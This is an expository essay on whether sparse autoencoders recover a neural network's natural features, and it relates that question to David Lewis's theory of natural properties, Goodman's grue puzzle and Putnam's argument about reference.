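# Whether interpretability methods recover a neural network's natural features, and what "natural" means

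## The question, and how sparse autoencoders work

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers usually describe this internal activity in terms of features, which are properties, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents or computes with. A standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks the first network's activity into a few parts at a time. Some researchers think a network has a definite set of features that a good method will find, while others think its activity can be divided in many ways and the interpreter chooses one to suit the job. Philosophers had a version of this dispute long before neural networks. David Lewis held that some properties are natural, in the sense that sharing them makes things objectively similar.

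Different lists of features can describe the same layer equally well. Suppose a network processes texts that are in French or English and about football or cooking. At one layer it produces two numbers for each text. The first is 1 for French and −1 for English, and the second is 1 for football and −1 for cooking, so a French match report gives (1, 1) and an English recipe gives (−1, −1). One interpreter lists French, English, football and cooking as the features, so each text has two of them. Another lists French football, French cooking, English football and English cooking, so each text has exactly one. Both lists account exactly for every number the layer produces.

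Which list is right may depend on how the rest of the network uses the two numbers. If one later component sets the language of the next word from the first number alone, and another sets the subject matter from the second, then the network seems to work with languages and subjects, and "French football" is a combination made by the interpreter. But a different network might contain a later unit that responds only to French football. The right list may also depend on the interpreter's purpose. Someone who wants to filter out French football news has good reason to use the list of combinations.

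### Activations, directions and superposition

The pair of numbers in the example is an activation, the list of numbers a network produces at one layer for one input. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of that pattern.

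A single neuron, which supplies one number in the list, usually doesn't correspond to a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The paper also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

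The linear representation hypothesis treats directions, rather than neurons, as the units of representation. A network represents a concept by moving the activation along a particular direction, which may or may not line up with a neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, directions are the best representation of all concepts, and an activation is approximately a sum of them. In the weak version, this holds for only some concepts. The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can read many concepts off activations, and adding a direction to an activation can change the output in the expected way. The survey also lists representations that count against the strong version because they rely on nonlinear transformations or spread across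 several interacting subspaces. It concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings and not a general law.

Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a high-dimensional space can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features represented by nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another slightly, but this matters little when few features are present at once. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests rarely appear together, so they can share neurons without much confusion. The same rarity may allow researchers to separate the features. Working out a long list of feature strengths from a shorter list of numbers is normally impossible, as Bricken and colleagues point out, and becomes possible only because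 nearly all the strengths are zero.

Polysemantic neurons fit this hypothesis but do not establish it, and Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. In their example, a network has a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts the next word perfectly for A but has to split its probability evenly among three words for the other inputs, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two kinds of input, even though the network has no superposition.

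### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rebuilds activations from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent, and whether a latent matches a feature of the network is the question at issue. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version below, with the notation slightly simplified. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, an encoder computes how active each latent $i$ is:

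$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $c_i$ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero, so that a latent is either off or positively active. A decoder then adds up one learned direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ per latent, each in proportion to that latent's activity, plus a constant $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

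The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

The first term, the reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. Without it, the encoder could produce sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds up the activity of all the latents. It favors descriptions with little total activity, which in practice means few active latents. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to match,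 with no gain in sparsity. The experimenter chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

Neither term in the loss measures what the network later does with the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, therefore distinguishes recovering a network's underlying structure from achieving a low loss.

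In the football and cooking example, the loss favors the list of combinations even if every later layer handles language and subject separately. When every direction has length 1 and the constant is zero, the list of languages and subjects rebuilds the point (1, 1) with one unit of activity along the French direction and one along the football direction, for a total of 2. The list of combinations rebuilds the same point with a single latent on the diagonal, whose activity is √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries have four latents and no reconstruction error, so only the penalty differs, and it is lower for the combinations. Some newer designs, which Barez and colleagues describe, replace the penalty with a fixed number of latents that may be active on each input. If the experimenter sets that number to one, the list of languages and subjects can no longer rebuild the activations. If it is two,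 both lists can, and their loss is the same.

Real dictionaries are far larger, and their reconstructions are not exact. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

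### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the network, collects the passages that activate the latent most, and looks for what they have in common. The best-known example from Claude 3 Sonnet is a latent in the largest dictionary whose top passages nearly all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds, more weakly, to similar bridges and other monuments.

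Templeton and colleagues checked such labels by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well about a thousand activating passages per latent fitted the proposed description. Passages that activated the latent strongly fitted the description, and the fit got worse as activation weakened. These scores measure whether the latent activates when the bridge is absent. The researchers had more trouble measuring the opposite error, where the latent stays inactive even though the bridge is present.

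The smallest of the three dictionaries has a latent for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Each label fits its latent reasonably well, but the same mention of the bridge can count as a particular landmark or as an example of a general type, depending on which latents the interpreter looks at.

A label is best treated as a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah and colleagues do. It should predict the latent's activity on new text, including near misses chosen to expose its errors. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe that predicting when a latent fires establishes a correlation, not the latent's causal role in the network. They also note that automated scores can be high even on random structure.

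### Senses of "feature"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "feature", which researchers use in at least three ways. One meaning is a basic unit of the network's computation, like a variable that an engineer recovers when reconstructing a program from compiled code. Language is a feature of the example network in this sense only if the later computation uses it as a unit.

In practice, researchers often use "feature" more loosely, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the network represents in a way they can manipulate to get a sensible change in behaviour. Barez and colleagues use a similar definition, which requires a feature's activity to predict a concept and causally affect its expression. "French football" could qualify even if the network has no separate use for it, because pushing the activation along the diagonal changes language and subject together.

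Theoretical work often starts by assuming that features exist. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list and then derive the consequences.

Evidence for a feature in one of these senses may not be evidence for it in another. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss an experiment by Makelov and others in which editing activations along a direction changed the network's answer as intended. The direction had two parts, one that tracked the concept but was not connected to the output, and another that could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit worked through a route that the network had not used before the intervention, so its success did not show how the network normally computes its answer.

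The word "feature" is also ambiguous between something inside the network and something outside it. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects passages from well-known papers that use the word both ways, for something connected to other features by weights and for something in the world, such as a dog's head. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here called its carrier, from its content. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the proposed carrier is a direction in the middle layer and the proposed content is the bridge.

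Researchers can agree on which part of a network carries a representation and still disagree about what it represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for cat-shaped things, and whether it is the inputs that cause it, the behaviour it leads to, the training examples, or its relations to other representations. Researchers may also find different carriers for the same content. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

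### Four separate questions

The question whether SAEs find a network's real features contains four others:

- Existence: does the network have privileged features, meaning features singled out by facts about the network and not by the interpreter's choice?
- Uniqueness: if it does, is there only one such set?
- Recovery: do current methods find them?
- Dependence on the interpreter: does the right answer change with the interpreter's goals, methods and limits?

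Answering "no" to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the later layers of the example network use only language and subject, and use them separately, and that this is enough to make those features privileged and unique. If the interpreter's text contains only French football reports and English recipes, every activation is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and no SAE trained on these activations can separate language from subject. Recovery fails even though the features exist and are the only privileged set.

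Peng and colleagues make the same point about features that always occur together, and *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that an SAE does not reveal "the" unique set of features. This is a sound warning about the method, but it does not show that there is nothing to find. An interpreter who also has French recipes could separate the two properties. The two interpreters can discover different features because they have different text, even though the network's computation is the same.

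If the network is changed so that one later unit depends on language alone and another responds only to French football, both lists have some claim to be privileged. That casts doubt on uniqueness but not on existence. Even if the network's own workings favoured no division, SAE results could still be consistent, because the loss might have a single lowest point and every training run might end with the same dictionary.

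### The hope for true features

The current debate developed around the two Anthropic papers. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They officially stayed agnostic, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models suggested that features exist beyond any one model. They also worried that more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms might extract features from the activations that the network itself could not access, and they preferred the SAE partly because it resembles the network's own layers.

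The main doubt at that stage was whether the method would work on large models. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that it could by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet. They found latents for people, places and types of computer code. Many of these latents responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. They had no agreed standard for judging a dictionary, so they used the training loss as a stand-in.

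Larger dictionaries did not settle what the latents were. How many features emerged, and how specific they were, depended on the settings experimenters chose. Researchers later tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be divided further. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is one true decomposition to find. They would judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention.

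A 2026 theorem by Peng and colleagues supports a conditional version of this hope. They prove that if activations really are sums of a few features from a fixed list, and if the directions are well behaved and the inputs varied enough, then no other exact dictionary matches the list in both size and number of features per input. No other exact dictionary uses fewer features per input, and any smaller one needs at least twice as many for some inputs. (The theorem doesn't cover the football and cooking example, because both of its dictionaries contain opposite directions that cancel.) The theorem concerns whether the list is unique and assumes that it exists. Peng and colleagues say they have not proved this assumption, and they allow that the strength of their conclusion might count as evidence against it. Barez and colleagues describe identifiability, the condition that the data and assumptions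 allow only one answer up to harmless relabelling, as a persistent problem for SAEs, and they leave open whether researchers should expect a unique description of a network at all.

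## Lewis on natural properties and interpretation

David Lewis's account of natural properties explains how one way of dividing things up could be objectively better than another. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis counts any set of things as a property, so there are a vast number of properties. The property of being a donkey is the set of all donkeys, actual and merely possible. A set containing one sparrow, one left shoe and the coffee in one cup is also a property, although its members have little in common.

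When properties are this abundant, sharing one is no evidence of similarity. Take four texts: a French match report, a French recipe, an English match report and an English recipe. They form 16 sets, counting the empty one. The French match report and the French recipe both belong to exactly four of these sets, but so do the French match report and the English recipe, and so does every other pair. With $n$ things, any two share $2^{n-2}$ properties, however similar or different they are. Lewis makes the same point without limiting the number of things. He says that any two share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Similarity makes sense only if some properties count for more than others.

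### Natural properties and their degrees

Lewis calls a property natural if sharing it makes things resemble each other and it bears on what they can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis thought it was the job of physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, and his candidates include mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. Together, the perfectly natural properties should be just enough to describe the world completely.

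Lewis leaves open what makes a property natural. One option is that the things that have it share a universal, an entity wholly present in each of them. The philosopher D. M. Armstrong had argued for a sparse theory of universals. A second option is to accept naturalness as a basic fact with no further explanation, and a third is to explain it through basic facts about which things resemble each other. On all three options, the difference between natural and unnatural properties is objective.

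Most everyday properties are natural only to a degree. In a second paper, Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, ranks the silver things above the metal things, and puts the green things lower still. He suggests that less natural properties are connected to the perfectly natural ones by "chains of definability", and that longer chains mean less naturalness. J. R. G. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, spells this out. Start with a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, and add logical words such as "and", "not" and "every". The degree of a property $P$ is then the length of its shortest definition in that language:

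$$\ell(P) = \min\{\,|\varphi| : \text{necessarily, anything has } P \text{ if and only if it satisfies } \varphi\,\}$$

A simple way to measure a definition's length is to count its connectives. If having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each has degree 0, and the property of having both has degree 1. Properties with higher degrees are less natural.

### Green and grue

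Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the 1950s to raise a puzzle about learning from experience. A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future date $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before $t$.

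It is tempting to reply that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered with a second word, "bleen", which swaps the colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green" and "blue":

| | Someone examines it before $t$ | Nobody examines it before $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| A grue thing is | green | blue |
| A bleen thing is | blue | green |
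| A green thing is | grue | bleen |
| A blue thing is | bleen | grue |

If $E$ stands for "someone examines it before $t$", then grue is "($E$ and green) or (not $E$ and blue)", and green is "($E$ and grue) or (not $E$ and bleen)". Both definitions have the same form, with four connectives each, so we can't use their length to distinguish green from grue until we decide which words to start from.

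The same problem affects scientific theories. Williams repeats an example of Lewis's in which someone takes any theory $T$, however complicated, and introduces a predicate $F$ that means "is such that $T$ is true". The theory then shrinks to the statement that something is $F$.

Lewis starts from the perfectly natural properties, which include neither green nor grue. Suppose that in the language of physics green takes $g$ connectives to define, blue takes $b$, and $E$ takes $e$. Substituting these definitions into the definition of grue gives one with $g + b + 2e + 4$ connectives. A shorter definition of grue may exist, but there's no reason to expect one with fewer than $g$. Speakers who grew up with "grue" can define "green" in four connectives, but this doesn't change how many connectives green takes to define in the language of physics.

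But they could also invent a grue-like version of charge, and counting connectives wouldn't rule it out. Lewis has to say that charge is perfectly natural and its rival isn't, whatever words anyone uses. His answer to Goodman's symmetry therefore rests on this objective starting point, and the definitions only extend the distinction to other properties.

### Putnam's argument

Natural properties also have work to do in Lewis's account of meaning, where he uses them against an argument by Hilary Putnam. Lewis restates the argument in his own way and warns that he may not have Putnam exactly right. It goes as follows:

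1. Suppose that only one thing settles what our words refer to: the correct interpretation is whichever one makes our total theory of the world true.
2. If the theory is consistent, there is some collection of objects, called a model, and some assignment of those objects to its words that makes every sentence in it true.
3. If the world contains enough things, we can pair each object in the model with a different thing in the world, and let each word apply to the partners of the objects it applied to before. Every sentence stays true.
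4. We can choose the pairs in countless ways, so countless interpretations make the theory true, and by step 1 they are all correct.
5. It follows that our words have no definite reference, and that our theory can't be false unless it is inconsistent or the world has too few things in it.

A theory with two sentences, "coal is white" and "snow is not white", comes out true if "coal" refers to snow and "snow" refers to coal. True theories also have unwanted interpretations. "Snow is white" stays true if the names are swapped in the same way and "white" applies to each of the two things whenever the other is white. The sentence then means that coal's partner, snow, is white.

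Putnam aimed the argument at ideal theories, the ones that inquiry would produce in the long run, but Lewis notes that it works for any consistent theory. The argument also doesn't need the advanced theorem of logic that Putnam emphasised. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had already published its main idea in 1928. A similar construction causes problems for researchers who search neural networks for algorithms.

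Lewis thinks the conclusion is incredible and rejects the first step, arguing that something besides the truth of our theory must limit what our words refer to. If someone proposes that a word must refer to whatever causes us to use it, Putnam would treat the proposal as "just more theory", adding it to the total theory and reinterpreting "causes" along with everything else. Lewis answers that the constraint requires the word and its referent to actually stand in the causal relation, not merely that an interpretation make a statement about causes come out true. A sceptic can always question the words used to describe a constraint, but the constraint can still hold.

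### Eligible referents

Lewis doubts that the missing constraint is causal. He thinks that when causes matter to reference, it is usually because speakers think of the thing in causal terms, for example as the person from whom a name came down to them. He holds instead that some of the things a word could refer to are more eligible than others because they are more natural. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism. The proposal came from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not one himself.

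Objects, like properties, differ in how eligible they are as referents. Lewis compares his cat, Bruce, with a cat-shaped chunk of changing matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. Bruce is the more eligible referent because the density and chemical make-up of matter change abruptly at his edges, while nothing in particular changes at the edges of the chunk.

Eligibility is a matter of degree, and Lewis trades it off against making the theory true. Williams proposes adding up the definition lengths of everything an interpretation assigns to the basic vocabulary. With a weight $k$ for how much naturalness matters, we can write the trade-off for an interpretation $I$ as a score:

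$$\text{score}(I) = \text{fit}(I) - k\sum_{w}\ell\big(I(w)\big)$$

Here $w$ runs over the basic words and $I(w)$ is what the interpretation assigns to each. The interpretation with the highest score is correct. Neither author gives a value for $k$, and Lewis says the terms of the trade are vague, which leaves some indeterminacy. He thinks stages in the life of a rabbit are hardly less eligible than rabbits as referents for "rabbit". He accepts this moderate indeterminacy and objects only to the radical kind in Putnam's conclusion.

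The trade-off explains how words can refer to unnatural properties. "Grue" refers to grue because no other property fits people's use of the word nearly as well. The trade-off also explains why people had words for cats and stones long before they had any for the properties of quarks. The correct interpretation is the one that does best overall, and interpreting "cat" as a property of quarks would make nearly everything people say about cats false.

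Williams gives another reason to think that naturalness attracts reference. Before Einstein, people believed that whether two events are simultaneous doesn't depend on who is observing them. We usually say that they were talking about simultaneity and had a false belief about it. Some contrived, disjunctive property would make more of their statements true, but it seems wrong to say they were talking about that property. We should expect this if words tend to refer to natural properties even when that makes fewer statements true.

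### Interpreting thoughts

Theories are only a small part of what people do with language, and Lewis concedes that Putnam's version of the problem leaves out conversation and thought. But he thinks the same problem arises for thought. Suppose we want to work out what someone believes and wants from their evidence and behavior. An interpretation gives them a probability and a value for each way the world might be. It fits if the person does what would best serve those values, given those probabilities.

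An example shows why fit isn't enough. In world A all emeralds are green. In world B all emeralds are grue, so those that nobody examines before $t$ are blue. A jeweller has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both worlds. A sensible interpretation assigns world A a probability of 0.9 and a value of 10, and world B a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. The two worlds then contribute 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 to the expected value of the jeweller's actions. If the two worlds swap both their probabilities and their values, the total is still 9, but the jeweller is interpreted as expecting unexamined emeralds to be blue and hoping that they are. The perverse belief and desire cancel out, so no behaviour could distinguish the two interpretations.

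Lewis rules out the perverse interpretation with principles of charity, under which we should attribute to people the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with their history. These principles favour green over grue because green is more natural. He gives the same answer to a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Let "quaddition" be an operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever either number is above some limit. If a person has never worked with numbers that large, their behaviour doesn't show whether they mean to add or to quadd. Lewis says that they mean to add, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". A person could decide to quadd, but they would have to say or think something special, whereas they mean addition by default.

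### What Lewis held

Lewis's two papers contain two accounts of what naturalness does, and philosophers disagree about which one he believed. On the common reading, a predicate means the most natural property that more or less fits how people use it. The passages on Putnam support this reading. In 1983 Lewis says that reference consists partly in "eligibility of the referent", and in 1984 that the correct interpretations best balance eligibility with making the theory true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, attributes to Lewis a version of the view that total theory settles reference, and finds a tension between it and Lewis's refusal to explain thought in terms of language.

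In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson rejects this reading, which he once accepted. He points to the cautions around those passages. At the start of the 1984 paper, Lewis says he will discuss language on Putnam's terms, although it would be better to begin with beliefs and desires before turning to language. In a footnote there, he refers the reader to the last part of the 1983 paper for his treatment of thought. In that part, naturalness enters through charity, in the preference for green over grue.

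Weatherson therefore reads Lewis as giving naturalness an indirect role. It affects which beliefs are reasonable, reasonable beliefs affect how we should interpret people's minds, and the contents of their minds settle what their sentences mean. On this reading, "use plus naturalness" is a handy rule for working out what a predicate means in a language we mostly understand already, rather than the theory itself.

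Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, goes further and argues that Lewis could have dropped naturalness without much damage to his theory. In the theory of language that Lewis defended from 1969 onwards, the meaning of a sentence comes from a convention about when to say it. Single words have no such conventions, and Lewis didn't mind if different assignments of referents to words gave the same results for whole sentences. Schwarz finds only one direct use of naturalness in this theory, for sentences so long that nobody ever says them. For thought, he suspects that ordinary charity could mostly replace naturalness. People don't typically want mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and we can say so without a general theory of natural properties. Schwarz thinks that when Lewis appealed to naturalness, he was strengthening a theory he didn't hold,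 as he often did.

The explicit cautions make it hard to treat the passages on Putnam as Lewis's considered theory of words. Even Williams, who develops the direct version in detail, describes the theory in those passages as a simplified stand-in. The text gives less support to the idea that naturalness hardly mattered to Lewis. He ends the 1983 paper by saying that we have no idea how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally eligible. Schwarz may be right that ordinary charity is enough, but he would then be correcting Lewis's view.

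The difference matters when applying Lewis to neural networks. On the common reading, a researcher labelling the latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge should choose the most natural property that fits the passages that activate it. On Weatherson's reading, this rule comes from standards for reasonable belief, so the researcher would first need some reason to apply those standards to a single part of a network. On either reading, eligibility concerns what the latent represents and doesn't determine which direction in the activations to examine.

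### Long definitions

A definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge would be absurdly long. Lewis accepts this, but says that the definitions of really unnatural properties would be far longer, and only relative length matters to him. Nobody has written out even one of these definitions, so the claim that their lengths rank everyday properties correctly is a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* calls it an entirely open question whether the proposal succeeds.

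The order may be wrong in one sort of case. Weatherson discusses an objection, from an earlier paper by Williams, that relies on an interpretation in which every English sentence is about a mathematical model. This interpretation makes ordinary sentences true, and its words refer to very natural parts of the model. "The beer is in the fridge" then states a mathematical fact. If short definitions and true sentences were all that mattered, this interpretation might beat the ordinary one.

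Weatherson replies that use includes what people do when they hear a sentence. When O'Leary says the beer is in the fridge, Daniels walks to the fridge. This makes sense if Daniels now believes there is beer there, but not if he has merely heard some mathematics. The reply works, but it relies heavily on rational behaviour to exclude strange interpretations. Naturalness is still needed to separate green from grue, where behaviour is the same.

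Williams raises a different worry about definitions from physics. The ancient Romans knew nothing about charge or quarks, so it seems odd that distance from those properties should help determine what their words meant. A defender can answer that we should believe a theory that gives the right results about reference, and that we thereby discover the importance of fundamental properties. Williams doubts that this will satisfy anyone who wants to know why those properties matter to reference. The indirect reading reduces the puzzle somewhat, since the Romans could have reasonable beliefs. But its defenders must then explain why a property's distance from physics should affect how reasonable it is to believe in.

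### One property for many roles

So far naturalness has had to account for similarity, causal power, reasonable prediction and reference. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, ask whether any single ranking of properties could do everything that Lewis wanted. They suggest that philosophers should stop arguing over whether to "accept" natural properties and ask how much of this combined role some ranking fills. Their list of roles includes these:

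- Two possible worlds can't differ in any way unless they differ in their perfectly natural properties.
- The perfectly natural properties are independent of one another.
- Two things are perfect duplicates if their parts match in all perfectly natural properties and relations.
- We find out which properties are perfectly natural by empirical research.
- A property is more natural if its definition in perfectly natural terms is simpler.

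The first two roles can't pick out a unique set of properties. Dorr and Hawthorne show that if one set fills both, so does the set of its negations. They also construct rivals with "if and only if". For a simple case, suppose that $F$ and $G$ are independent and together settle every fact. Then $F$ and "$F$ if and only if $G$" are also independent and settle the same facts. For example, if a thing has $F$, and has either both $F$ and $G$ or neither, then it has $G$. So a complete description of the world with no redundancy need not be unique.

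Lewis can reply that the other roles of natural properties narrow the choice. Requiring duplicates to match in their natural properties doesn't exclude negations, since two things that match in every property also match in every negation. Resemblance is a better test, because gold things resemble each other in being gold, but a cloud and a shoe don't resemble each other in not being gold. For this reason, the sparse theory of universals that Lewis borrows from Armstrong has no universal for "not golden".

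The more roles we add, though, the less likely it is that one ranking will fill them all. Weatherson thinks no one ranking fills even two of them, similarity and prediction. We easily generalise about the colours of emeralds, but colours are not very natural by the standards of physics. Being an electron is extremely natural, but someone who didn't know this would have no special reason to generalise from one electron to the next. The property of living in a world where all emeralds are green makes for no similarity, since everything in that world has it, yet it is far more reasonable to believe that we have it than to believe that we live in a world where all emeralds are grue. Weatherson concludes that prediction depends on a different kind of naturalness than similarity does, and that, through charity, meaning depends on this kind too.

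Dorr and Hawthorne allow for intermediate positions in which different rankings of properties fill different parts of the naturalness role. If one of these positions is right, each part could still be objective, but Lewis would be wrong to assume that the properties that make things similar are the same ones that guide belief and attract reference.

### Whether naturalness works from outside

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, accepts that naturalness often affects what we refer to and asks whether it does so independently of what speakers think. "Gold" refers to the element and not to a mixed category that includes fool's gold. But speakers who learn the chemistry agree that fool's gold isn't gold, so they evidently meant the word for a natural kind of stuff all along. "Canberra" doesn't seem to work like this, and speakers don't expect the city to be a natural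 unit. Because the influence of naturalness varies with what speakers expect, Chalmers thinks it comes from their own understanding of the word. He calls this weak reference magnetism. In the strong version, which he attributes to Lewis, naturalness limits reference independently of that understanding.

Chalmers tests the strong version by asking whether naturalness could ever overrule the judgment of speakers who know all the relevant facts and have thought carefully. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, because a rectangle is simpler than the real outline, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. He finds this unbelievable. But if naturalness never overrules such judgments, it seems to add nothing to what speakers already intend.

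A defender can say that naturalness only decides between interpretations that otherwise fit equally well, and that Putnam's argument shows there are always such ties. Chalmers calls this perhaps the best reply. If speakers intend "gold" to refer to a natural kind, the word "natural" itself needs a referent, which something outside the theory has to provide because adding more theory can't. Chalmers agrees, but points out that naturalness may need to fix the meaning of only one word, "natural", after which speakers' intentions can fix the meanings of other words. He finds this picture odd and prefers to explain meaning in other ways, for example by the role that words play in inference.

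Chalmers's objection is strongest against the common reading of Lewis. On Weatherson's reading, naturalness helps determine what speakers believe in the first place, so there are no settled judgments for it to override. Chalmers's suggestion to base interpretation on inference doesn't remove the need for naturalness. The jeweller's inferences about the emeralds she has seen are the same whether she believes emeralds are green or grue, so an account based on inference would still have to explain why green is the better interpretation.

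### Why naturalness does not depend on the interpreter

Lewis uses naturalness to decide between interpretations, but he holds that it is objective. He explicitly denies that properties become natural because people take an interest in them or think about them. In his view, we can't define the natural properties as the ones people think about, because without natural properties there would be no fact about what people think about.

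Under this constraint, someone who interprets the jeweller as believing that emeralds are grue is mistaken, however well the interpretation fits her behaviour or suits the interpreter's purposes. Interpreters with different interests should reach the same answer, except where the trade-off between fit and naturalness is too vague to settle the question.

Williams questions whether Lewis is entitled to so much objectivity about reference. He imagines Sensible Sandy, who measures the length of definitions starting from the perfectly natural properties, and Crazy Cate, who starts from a scrambled set of properties and so gets different referents. Williams argues that the choice between the two measures may ultimately be a matter of convention, although within Lewis's framework one convention could still be objectively best. Even if he is right, only the link between naturalness and reference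 becomes conventional. Charge would still make things similar in a way that Cate's scrambled version of it would not. Naturalness itself would depend on us only under a different theory, such as Goodman's answer to the grue puzzle, which relied on the predicates people have actually used to make predictions.

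## Accounts on which naturalness depends on the interpreter

Goodman explained the difference between green and grue by the fact that people had made predictions with "green" for centuries and none with "grue" before he invented it. As Scholz (2025) describes the account in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, some past predictions happened to succeed, people kept the words they had used in them, and those words became entrenched. A predicate is projectible if we can reasonably extend it from examined cases to new ones, and for Goodman the projectible predicates are the entrenched ones. On this account, naturalness is relative to a history of use.

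Goodman gives no independent guarantee that entrenched predicates will keep working. He thinks our practices and our standards are each right if they fit the other. In a preface to Goodman's book, Putnam called this a circle "or better a spiral", and said Goodman considered it virtuous. The account plausibly describes how people choose between hypotheses, but it is less useful for judging whether they chose well, since a different history would have entrenched different predicates.

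### Eligibility relative to a language

Lewis measured how natural a property is by the length of its definition in the language of physics. J. R. G. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, considers measuring that length in any starting language $L$ and trading it off against fit as before. If $L$ is the language of physics, this is Lewis's theory. If $L$ is English, "shoe" and "string" need no definition. Williams sees this as an advantage, since he says he has no idea how anyone would define shoes in terms of microphysics. He calls this kind of eligibility parochial because it depends on what one community has words for.

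Williams shows that if we only rank properties as more or less natural, without using the lengths of their definitions, there may be no best interpretation. Suppose three interpretations, A, B and C, differ over what "rock", "tree" and "human" refer to. For "rock", A assigns the most natural property, then B, then C. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. A then does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so no interpretation is best overall. Lengths of definitions avoid this problem because we can add them up.

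Williams also lists what goes wrong if $L$ is English:

- Before Einstein, physicists' use of "mass" fitted two quantities equally well, rest mass and rest mass plus kinetic energy. Lewis can predict that the word referred to rest mass, the more natural of the two. English has a single word for both, so the parochial account predicts only that "mass" refers to mass.
- Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". The English word would attract the reference of "vert", and the account would get the French word wrong.
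- Speakers can use "that" to pick out almost anything, including a scrambled version of green, which would then have a very short definition.
- Creatures in an alien environment could presumably refer to things around them for which English has no words.

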